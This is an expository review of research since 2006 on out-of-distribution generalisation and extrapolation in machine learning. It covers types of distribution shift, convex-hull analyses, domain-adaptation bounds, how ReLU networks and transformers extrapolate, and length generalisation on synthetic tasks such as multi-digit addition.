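# Out-of-distribution generalisation and extrapolation in machine learning: the evidence since 2006

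## What counts as outside the training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to answer correctly on data that differ systematically from the data it learned from. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. This ability matters because people often build a model in one setting and use it in another. For example, a hospital may buy software developed on other hospitals' scans, or a weather service may use a model during a heatwave hotter than any in its archive.

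Researchers usually test a model by shuffling their examples, setting some aside at random, training on the rest and counting the errors on the part they set aside. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey of the field, *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, that this practice assumes training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so that P_train(x, y) = P_test(x, y), where x is the input and y the correct answer. If that holds, a model that makes few errors on a large enough training sample should also make few on new data. A random split guarantees that it holds because both parts come from the same pool, so the test leaves out differences between the training data and data from elsewhere. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), however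 large or small the difference.

### A useless rule that passes the standard test

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) arranged pictures of animals and vehicles from the NICO collection by background (snow, forest, beach or grass). In the 3,280 training pictures, 1,580 of the 1,640 animals are in a forest or on grass, and 1,580 of the 1,640 vehicles are on snow or a beach. The pairing is reversed in most of the 400 test pictures, where 180 of the 200 animals are on snow or a beach and 180 of the 200 vehicles are in a forest or on grass.

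A rule that ignores the object and answers "animal" when the background is forest or grass and "vehicle" when it is snow or beach is right on about 96% of the training pictures. It would therefore also score about 96% on any random sample held back from them, but it scores 10% on the test pictures. A model that recognised animals 96% of the time would get the same score as the rule on the held-back sample. Using more pictures from the same source or holding back a larger share would not distinguish the two.

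### Kinds of shift

The usual names for shifts come from splitting the joint distribution into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x): how often each input occurs, and how likely each answer is given the input. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. A clinic with older patients but the same diseases at each age is an example. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) itself: after a recession, borrowers with the same income and the same debts default more often. (Tamang and colleagues also file new classes under this heading, such as a fox shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Recognising that an input belongs to no known class is a different task, usually called OOD detection.)

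Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. Influenza produces the same symptoms in July as in January, but fewer people have it in July. By Bayes' theorem, someone with a cough is then less likely to have influenza, so P(y|x) changes too. The categories of shift are therefore less separate than their names suggest.

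In subpopulation shift, the data consist of groups, and only their proportions change. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions, Σ α_g P_g, and the test distribution as the same sum with different weights, Σ β_g P_g. The new weights are unknown in advance, so the cautious aim is to keep error low on the worst group. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on that group. In Waterbirds, a popular image dataset where bird type and background are correlated, the largest training group has 3,498 of the 4,795 images and the smallest has 56. A model that misclassified all 56 would lose little more than one percentage point of average training accuracy. Yang and colleagues also allow a group to have zero training weight, which makes the problem harder in kind because that group has no training examples to reweight.

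The type of shift in the NICO example depends on which inputs one counts. Half the pictures show animals in both the training and test sets, and each background appears in a quarter of the pictures in both, so neither the labels nor the backgrounds changed in frequency. If the input is the whole photograph, the correct label for a given photograph is unchanged and only the mix of photographs is new, with animals on snow or beach rising from under 2% of the pictures to 45%. This is covariate shift, and also subpopulation shift. If the input is the background alone, this is concept shift, because the chance that a forest picture shows an animal fell from 96% to 10%.

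Ye and colleagues cut the matter differently, and for judging experiments their division is probably the more useful one. They look at features that do not determine the answer, such as background or drawing style. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two settings, as when a model trains on photographs and faces sketches. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both settings but go with different answers. Write z for such a feature, p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution:

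Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over the z found in only one setting.

Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over the z found in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. With the four backgrounds as z, the NICO split has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of about 0.86. Most image sets come without a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training pictures from test pictures and calculate both shifts from the features it learns. PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, scores 0.81 for diversity and 0.00 for correlation. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time, scores 0.00 for diversity and 0.55 for correlation.

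These estimates are rough. For NICO, the method gives 0.11 and 0.24, far below the 0.86 that the background tags imply. For the tissue slides of Camelyon17, it gives a diversity shift of 1.07 ± 0.80, although the same paper proves that diversity shift cannot exceed 1.

### Three meanings of "outside"

Every combination of object and background in the NICO test also occurs at least 30 times in training. The test is outside the training data only in the weakest sense, which is that its distribution is different.

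In a stronger sense, an input is outside the training data if it lies outside the support, the region where the training distribution has any probability. Researchers have only a finite sample from the support, so they often substitute the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points. Prediction inside the hull is then interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives a medical example. If the patients in the training data are between 25 and 60, a patient of 70 is outside the hull. But if the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40, a Hispanic patient of 50 is outside it too, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is new.

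A point can lie inside the hull of the training data but outside the support, in a hole that the data surround. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA²Ms*, created such holes by cutting connected regions out of the interior of 40 tables of data, then tested models on the removed data. The opposite case, a point inside the support but outside the hull, is normal in high dimensions.

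"Outside" can also refer to a model's learned representation, the list of numbers into which a network's inner layers convert each input. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. The network handled nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Seven is interpolation on the number line, where it lies between six and eight, but not in binary, where every even number ends in 0 and the last digit therefore never varied in training. A later study of materials uses this distinction to separate statistical from representational novelty.

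### Why almost everything lies outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often ordinary test points fall outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem about points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is smaller. The theorem concerns the limit, but its threshold gives a rough sense of how many points are needed, about 1,100 for 30 dimensions, 670,000 for 50, and 11 trillion for 100. So many are needed because a point is outside the hull if it lies beyond every training point in even one direction, and high-dimensional space has a great many directions.

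The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues cut small patches from the images in three standard collections, or shrank the images, and found that the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they kept more pixels, becoming negligible long before full size. They then repeated the check on 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen dimensions of the 512-dimensional representation learned by a network called ResNet-18.

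| Test images inside the training hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| MNIST, untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR, untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet, untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |

Whether test images fall outside the hull of the training data is a poor measure of difficulty, so the paper's title doesn't show that networks extrapolate well. The test images here are random draws from the same collections as the training images, which is the easiest kind of test. If those count as extrapolation, then so does a chest X-ray shown to a network trained on holiday photographs. The table also supports this point, since on CIFAR and ImageNet an untrained network with random weights has almost the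 same share of test images inside the hull as the trained one. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull is no guide to how well a model will generalise.

There is also no number of dimensions below which test cases are sure to fall inside the convex hull of the training set. Yousefzadeh and Cao found a considerable portion of test cases outside the hull in a data set with only 23 features and more than a million samples. For CIFAR-10 images, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports a distance to the hull of about 27% of the hull's diameter.

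### The reply from the manifold

The standard objection is that images do not fill the space of possible pixel values. Nearly all combinations of pixels look like static, and natural pictures occupy a thin curved sheet within that space, called a manifold, which takes far fewer numbers to describe. A model might interpolate along the sheet while extrapolating in the surrounding space, because a point between two others along a curved sheet need not lie on the straight line joining them.

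In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined whether test images lie inside the convex hull of the training data, using small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He trained an autoencoder on the 128 values in each network's last hidden layer. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses its input to fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The original network kept its accuracy when given reconstructions from only eight numbers, and sometimes four. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull.

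Balestriero and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. In their simulations, a curve with only one intrinsic dimension still needed exponentially many samples for interpolation if it wound through many dimensions, because the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data. They also warned that compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. Every corner of a hypercube lies outside the hull of the others, but eight common techniques for plotting such data in two dimensions failed to preserve this property. Bonnasse-Gahot guards against this problem by using compression that preserves accuracy, so the network did not need the discarded information to classify. That seems a fair defence, though it covers only small networks and two easy datasets.

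Freeborn's other finding matters more for judging OOD tests. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training data, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image as predictors of a correct answer. Distance was the much stronger predictor, and membership had no reliable effect. The network was more likely to misjudge images far from any training example, even inside the hull, and usually got close ones right, even outside it. Freeborn concludes that both sides of the dispute are probably right, since most predictions are extrapolation as defined by the hull but close to interpolation on the data manifold, and networks do poorly on inputs outside the manifold.

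However, distance inside a model's own representation can detect diversity shift and miss correlation shift entirely. A network that had learned the background rule from the NICO pictures would place a cow on a beach very close to its training vehicles, because its features record little except the beach. The distance would be small, but the network would misclassify the cow.

### From early warnings to four checks

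Statisticians studied this problem before deep learning. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift and proposed weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its test density to its training density. The ratio has no finite value where the training density is zero, so the weighting cannot correct for test inputs that fall there.

*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) set the tone for later audits. Hand argued that comparisons of classification methods ignore important features of real problems, including population drift, the change of a population over time. He thought the difference in performance between simple and sophisticated methods was small enough that these neglected uncertainties may outweigh it. In a *Comment*, Friedman (2006) agreed that the first evidence for a new method is often suspect, but denied that this made the progress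 unreal. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that tools for handling drift existed, but asked how often anyone built them into a classifier.

The 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* brought scattered work together under one name. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of a dozen well-known image collections a picture came from, and it did far better than chance. The collections were meant to represent the visual world, but each had a distinctive look, and recognition models trained on one did worse on others.

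Four checks follow from these arguments, and a claimed success has to survive all of them.

Exposure is whether the model has met this kind of data anywhere in its training, including pretraining, an earlier round of learning on a large general collection. Pretraining can include data from the test domain. Liu and colleagues point out that the photographs in PACS resemble ImageNet, the collection on which most image networks are pretrained, and that ImageNet also contains many of the contexts that a successor to NICO treats as new. Sample contamination occurs when the training data include copies or near-copies of the test items. Domain contamination, where the training data include different items of the same kind, is harder to spot, and researchers have since measured it by retraining image models without the test domain.

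Whether a test is far from the training data should be judged by a measure that the researchers fixed before they saw the errors. Otherwise the argument can be circular, with "far" meaning only "where models fail". The shift estimates of Ye and colleagues meet this standard because they come from telling two sets of pictures apart and don't use errors on the actual task. Dimitriadis and colleagues used learner models to make their splits progressively harder. That is a reasonable way to build a stress test, but the difficulty of the resulting splits cannot then also be evidence that distance causes failure.

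Whether a test domain counts as outside the training data depends partly on whether the researchers chose the model without data from that domain. Training usually produces many candidate models with different settings, from which researchers pick one. In the NICO experiment, Ye and colleagues chose the model using a validation set with equal numbers of animals and vehicles on each background. A model that classifies by background scores only 50% on that set and is rejected, but it would have scored 96% on a validation set drawn from the training data. For Colored MNIST and their faces data, they used validation data that follow the test distribution. Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models, found that current methods rely on validation data with group labels, though choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without those labels.

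Comparing methods fairly requires a well-tuned baseline and a suitable score. Hand's point about simple methods applies here, because a new technique may beat a baseline only because the baseline was carelessly tuned. The score can also make a method look better than it is. Average accuracy hides how a model does on small groups, such as the one with 56 pictures in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy is the usual remedy, but Yang and colleagues found that raising it can lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is that share for the class where it is lowest.

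## What theory says about prediction beyond the data

Training data cannot determine a function's values where there are no data. If a function fits every training example, adding a bump in an empty region produces another function that fits equally well but can differ from the first by any amount inside the bump. More data from the region already sampled cannot show which function is correct. A model that predicts correctly outside the support of its training data therefore relies on an assumption about how the function continues, whether or not its builders knew it.

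Even simple functions can be close within the range of the data and far apart beyond it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare y = x² with the exponential y = 4^(x−1) on inputs from 1 to 2. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 the first is 2.25 and the second is 2. At x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144.

They also prove a limit on telling such candidates apart. Suppose there are n observations with noise of standard deviation σ, and the typical gap between the two candidates on the training range is ε. For at least one of the candidates, any test on these observations picks the right one with probability at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations and a gap one hundredth the size of the noise, that is 52%. Cross-validation and held-out error are tests of this kind. A million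 observations would settle this particular pair, but no number would separate two functions that agree exactly on the training range. (Data from several environments can rule out some candidates, which is the idea behind invariant-risk training methods.)

### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the function and compares the two domains instead. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers with two classes. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

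test error ≤ training-domain error + ½d + λ

The first term on the right is the classifier's error rate in the training domain. The second, the divergence, depends on H, the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of inputs in each domain. The term ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs in H, so it lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it requires no labels, and researchers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell the domains apart, much as Ye and colleagues did for their shift estimates. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors in the two domains that any single classifier in H achieves.

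Suppose that, for the NICO pictures, H contains both the rule that classifies by background and a perfect recogniser of animals. The two disagree on 4% of the training pictures and 90% of the test pictures, so ½d is at least 0.86. The recogniser is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The bound on the background rule's test error is at least 0.04 + 0.86 = 0.90, which equals its actual test error. The bound for the recogniser is at least 0.86, but its actual error is 0. The bound has to hold for the worst classifier with a given training error, so it can be exact for one model and too loose to be useful for another.

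The bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 1, because no error rate can exceed 1. This happens easily with flexible models, since ½d alone is close to 1 when the domains do not overlap and H is rich enough to separate them. Calculating λ also requires labels from the new domain. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, so training on the first domain alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new one.

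A better algorithm cannot avoid these terms. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points at equal steps along a line. The odd-numbered points form the training domain and all have the label 0, while the even-numbered points form the test domain. With classifiers that split the line at a threshold, the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both domains and so none can change its label. But the even-numbered points could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner sees the same data in both cases. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Covariate shift therefore guarantees nothing by itself, and both the divergence and λ have to be small.

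The same paper criticises Shimodaira's idea of weighting training examples to resemble the test inputs. It describes two learning problems that share the same training data and unlabelled test inputs. Weighting cuts the test error from 1 to 0 in the first problem but raises it from 0 to 1 in the second.

### What particular models do far from their data

A trained model is a single function, so we can examine what it predicts outside the range of its training data. Suppose we train several models on y = x² using inputs between −1 and 1, then compute each model's prediction at x = 3.

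| How the prediction continues past x = 1 | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| The true curve | 9 |
| A straight line with the slope at the edge | 5 |
| A decision tree | about 1 |
| A drift to the average training answer | 0.33 |

A decision tree divides the inputs into intervals and predicts the average training answer in each. Every input above 1 falls into the last interval, where the answers were just under 1, so the tree predicts just under 1 for all of them.

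The straight line is an idealised version of a ReLU network, whose units output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network is made of flat pieces, so it must eventually become linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens soon after the data end. Their theorem covers two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along any ray from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks like 1/t at distance t. In experiments with finite networks, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99. A line that continues x² from x = 1 with the slope there, 2, reaches only 5 at x = 3, where x² is 9. A real network's final slope depends on its training and may not be exactly 2, but the networks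 failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

Even when the target function is linear, extrapolation is reliable only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values, the errors became much larger. They connect this with spurious correlation, since training data in which camels appear only in deserts are also missing some directions.

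Other designs extrapolate differently. A single unit of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a whole network of them grows without limit on both sides. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that ReLU networks depart from the linear rule when the new point lies close to the origin. Layer normalisation is a step that rescales the values inside a layer. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that one such step keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from the data, though a bounded output will still be wrong about a quantity that keeps growing.

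The last row of the table comes from work on images and text. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which is the mean of the training targets for squared error and the share of each class for a classifier. The trend appeared on eight datasets. They measured distance by how well a separate classifier could tell new data from training data, without using errors on the task. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the other seven because they kept only misclassified test reviews to strengthen the shift, and models often make low-confidence predictions on such reviews anyway.

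Their explanation is that each trained layer responds mainly to a narrow range of directions. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until fixed constants inside the network dominate the output, which ends up near the best constant answer. This drift can be useful. If a model learns to predict a reward of −4 for a wrong label, 1 for a right one and 0 for abstaining, the best constant prediction for each of ten classes is −3.5, so a model that drifts towards it will abstain. The drift doesn't always occur, however. Digits altered to fool a classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a model that estimates age, which gave higher ages, possibly because it processed rough texture as wrinkles.

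The linear growth found by Xu and colleagues is compatible with the drift to a constant found by Kang and colleagues because the two results concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues increase the size of the input values without limit, while Kang and colleagues blur, rotate or restyle images whose pixel values stay in the usual range.

### Assumptions that license extrapolation

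In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) calculate how far apart two functions that agree on the training data can be at a distance δ beyond it, under different assumptions. The maximum gap is zero for linear functions, 2Lδ for functions whose slope stays between −L and L, and infinite for functions known only to be monotone. For example, suppose the training data come from x² and end at x = 1. The slope of x² reaches 6 at x = 3, so someone who knew only the data and that the slope stays between −6 and 6 could predict any value from −11 to 13 at that point.

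A network can extrapolate accurately when its inputs encode the correct functional form. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network on the sine function between −π and π, once on x itself and once on the pair (sin x, cos x). Both versions had an error of 0.3% inside that range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the first and 0.3% for the second. Because the pair repeats every 2π, the new inputs map to values that the training data already covered, so the second network only has to interpolate. Aguilar and colleagues knew the answer when they chose these features, so the experiment measures how much a correct assumption helps, but not whether a network could find it. A wrong assumption can lead to large errors. A polynomial of degree 9 stays within about 1% of the sine on the training range but reaches roughly 796 at 3π, where the sine is 0. If that polynomial were the true function,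 the periodic model's error would be 99.8%.

Pretraining doesn't remove the need for the assumption. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, reduced its error on the sine from 226.2% to 0.1% when given the periodic features, with no change to its weights. The right features were not enough for TabPFN on x². Taking logarithms of inputs and outputs turns that curve into a straight line, which ordinary linear regression extended from 2 to 10 with 3.2% error. TabPFN had 85.4% error with the same logarithms because it does not predict beyond the range of its training answers.

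Designers can also build the form of the target function into the network. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey, describes polynomial networks that extrapolate as polynomials of limited degree, whereas ReLU networks extrapolate as lines. Too high a degree can be worse than a line. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a network with two layers of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function well, but one with four layers did not.

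Extrapolation can rest on an assumption of strong smoothness instead of a known formula. *ANGLE* (2026) relies on the fact that two analytic functions, meaning functions that equal a power series around every point, agree everywhere if they agree on an interval. Noisy data can only show approximate agreement, though, and two analytic functions can nearly agree on an interval and still diverge outside it, as a sine and a polynomial fitted to it do. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how fast the error outside the support of the training data falls for a class of analytic functions. Its method needs an estimate of where the test inputs will lie. The guarantee no longer holds if the real function has a kink outside the support, as when ice starts to melt, and the training data can't show whether there is one.

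A symmetry lets a model generalise to inputs absent from its training data, such as a familiar object at a new angle. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) considers networks trained on some classes in every rotation and others in only a few. The analysis, which treats very wide networks as kernel methods, finds that conventional designs have no built-in way to extend the symmetry to the classes with few rotations. The designer has to supply it, and if the symmetry is false, training cannot correct the resulting errors. For example, a digit classifier built to ignore rotation must give 6 and 9 the same answer.

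Matching a network's structure to the task works in a similar way. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the road from there, then taking the smallest total. Xu and colleagues studied graph networks, which update each point of a network from its neighbours. If the designer builds in the minimum, the learned parts only have to add, a linear operation that they can extrapolate. Networks built this way predicted well on graphs with new sizes and edge weights. A network that sums over neighbours can also fit the training graphs, but its learned parts have to imitate the minimum, and they fail outside the training data. The codes that mark word positions in transformers similarly build in an assumption about inputs longer than those in training.

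Theories about new combinations of familiar factors usually assume that the factors' effects add up. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several guarantees based on this assumption, each valid in its own setting. But if two drugs are harmless alone and dangerous together, a model that adds their effects will miss the danger.

Engression, a method by Shen and Meinshausen, uses noise to learn about a function beyond the training data. The usual regression model is Y = g(X) + η, which adds the noise η to the function's output, so each observation is a noisy value of g at an input inside the support. Engression instead assumes Y = g(X + η). The noise then sometimes pushes an input near the edge of the support past the boundary, and the response carries information about g there. Using this information requires fitting the whole distribution of responses at each input, because fitting only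 the average loses it. If g is monotone near the edge and the noise never exceeds η_max, the method recovers g up to η_max beyond the last training input. For example, with training inputs up to 1 and noise up to 0.5, it recovers g up to 1.5.

On air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen trained models to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the second pollutant's readings. Beyond that range, predictions from ordinary networks scattered widely, while those from engression stayed accurate for some distance and then diverged moderately. If the noise is actually added outside the function, engression can fall back on a straight line. Shen and Meinshausen prove this only for a quadratic observed at two inputs. For y = x + x² observed at x = 1 and x = 2, the line gives 14 at x = 4, a mild failure given the true value of 20.

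*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends the approach to experiments that vary one input at a time, using a similar noise assumption to predict the outcomes of all combinations of inputs. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) carries the measure of room over to text. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) assumes that the tail of a distribution has a standard mathematical form, and needs samples only from the training distribution. If a different mechanism produces the most extreme events, the fitted tail will be wrong for those events.

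### From theorems to a trained system

Anyone with access to a trained model can run it on inputs far from its training data and see what it predicts, but they lack the correct answers to compare the predictions with. Theory can predict the likely shape of the error, such as a straight line where the true function curves, but it rarely gives a usable estimate of the error's size for a particular system. The most precise theorems cover infinitely wide or very shallow networks, and the conditions under which predictions drift to a constant are not known. For a large pretrained model, outsiders often cannot tell where the support of its training data ends.

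Theory can also show where new data would be most useful. Aguilar and colleagues prove that if two candidate curves diverge by at least r per unit past the boundary, they differ by as much, on average, across a strip of width √3·ε/r as they do inside the training range, where the gap is ε. For x² and the exponential alternative, that strip runs only from 2 to about 2.2. If precise measurements are possible there, a handful could show which curve is wrong, long before x = 10.

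## Synthetic tasks with a known rule

An experimenter who writes the rule behind a task can compute the correct answer for any input, however far it is from the training data. If the task is to reverse a string of letters, for example, there is a correct answer for a string of any length. The experimenter also generates the training examples, and so knows everything that a network trained from scratch was trained on. This lets the experimenter fix the distance between training and test inputs, for example as a number of letters, before seeing any errors.

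The network still has to find the rule, and different rules can fit all the training examples but disagree elsewhere. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) cites "quus", an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A network's answers show which of the two it has learned only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more.

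### Strings longer than any in training

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of generalisation to longer inputs. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the memory they require. Parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of 1s, needs only two states, to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Reversing a string needs a stack, where only the top item is accessible, while duplicating a string needs a tape, where every entry is accessible.

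A recurrent network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. An LSTM is an RNN that can also learn to count. Delétang and colleagues gave other RNNs a stack or a tape. They compared all these networks with the transformer, which processes all the symbols at once and is the design behind current language models.

| Output symbols correct at lengths 41–500 (%) | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
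|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sorting | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks. Recurrent networks mostly succeeded where their memory suited the task. More training data did not help the designs that failed, even when they fitted the training strings perfectly. Delétang and colleagues also examined the inner workings of some of the successful networks. On reversal, the network with a stack added each symbol to the stack until the input ended and then removed them one by one, which is better evidence that it had learned the right rule than any score.

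Each score is the best result across 10 random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, and several other settings. Delétang and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a design can learn the rule at all, so the table doesn't show how often an ordinary training run succeeds. Averaging over lengths also hides modest extrapolation. A model that duplicated strings perfectly up to length 64 and guessed on longer ones would score about 52.6%, roughly what the transformer scored. Their 90% threshold for success is lenient because the score counts single symbols. If the errors were independent, a model with 90% of symbols right would get a whole 100-symbol answer right about once in 38,000 attempts.

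### Why position encoding matters

The transformer's failures have a partial explanation in how it keeps track of order. Each symbol starts as a list of numbers and collects information from the others through attention, a weighted average in which better-matching symbols count for more. This average ignores order, so "ab" and "ba" look alike, and designers therefore add a code for each position. (Transformers that only look backwards, as most language models do, can work out positions without one.)

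If two numbers are written with the last digit first, the carry moves in reading order when they are added. Each step adds two digits and a carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and any large training set contains them all. Longer sums are new because their digits are in different positions. When two n-digit numbers and their sum are written as one string, the two digits added to get each digit of the answer lie n + 1 and 2n + 2 places before it. Training on numbers of up to 40 digits covers distances of up to 82 places, but adding 100-digit numbers involves distances of 101 and 202.

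*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that if a model learns a separate code for each position, the codes past the training length are undefined. A formula, such as a set of sine waves, gives a code for every position, but the layers that receive these codes have never processed the ones past the training length. Delétang and colleagues plotted the first layer's output for strings of different lengths and found that the outputs for 40 and 50 symbols looked similar, while those for 150 were completely different. On such long strings the network is extrapolating in the sense of the previous section, and there is no reason to expect its output to be correct.

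Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that models trained on 10-digit sums often failed on 11 digits by adding digits next to the right ones. To help the models find the right digits, they wrote a matching letter before each one, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They also used FIRE, a position encoding that puts the distance between two symbols and the position of the later one on a logarithmic scale, then divides the first by the second. This ratio never exceeds 1, however long the string is. They also drew position numbers at random from a range longer than the training strings, so that the models had already seen large position numbers before the test.

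The best model from 10 runs, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate at all, while those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25 and those trained on up to 30 reached 45. A model with 5 million parameters got 80% of the 100-digit sums right, and one with 268 million did worse.

Results also depended on chance. All 10 runs had almost no training error and perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Changing only the order of the training data produced large differences. Since good and bad runs did equally well on familiar lengths, nobody could have picked the good ones without testing on long sums. Choosing the best run therefore uses the test domain, which makes this a particularly clear case of the selection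 problem. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) still selects this way, scoring each configuration by the longest range that any of its five seeds reached.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, reported averages over three runs. Their Abacus embeddings encode each digit's place in its number, so that all units share one code and all tens another. Models trained on numbers of at most 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. The standard design averaged 92.9% on sums longer than those in training. Feeding the input to every layer and reusing some layers in a loop raised this to 99.1%.

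The exposure check shows that the network had already met every place code used in the 100-digit test. During training, McLeish and colleagues started the codes at a random number between 1 and 100, so numbers of up to 20 digits used codes up to 119. A 100-digit number in the test used codes 1 to 100. The method works for the same reason that the pair (sin x, cos x) worked for Aguilar and colleagues, which is that the encoding represents the new problem with familiar values. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their codes cannot go beyond the positions seen in training. The encoding helped much less with sorting. After training on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits, the best model sorted 4.5% of the lists correctly when both limits rose to 30.

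### Failures that position codes do not explain

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shifted the positions at random during training so that they covered every test position. Accuracy on longer strings improved but stayed imperfect, so familiar position codes are not enough on their own. Removing the codes had a similar effect. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, also aim to make test positions familiar, but they sample continuous values instead of whole numbers. They report better results on longer inputs.

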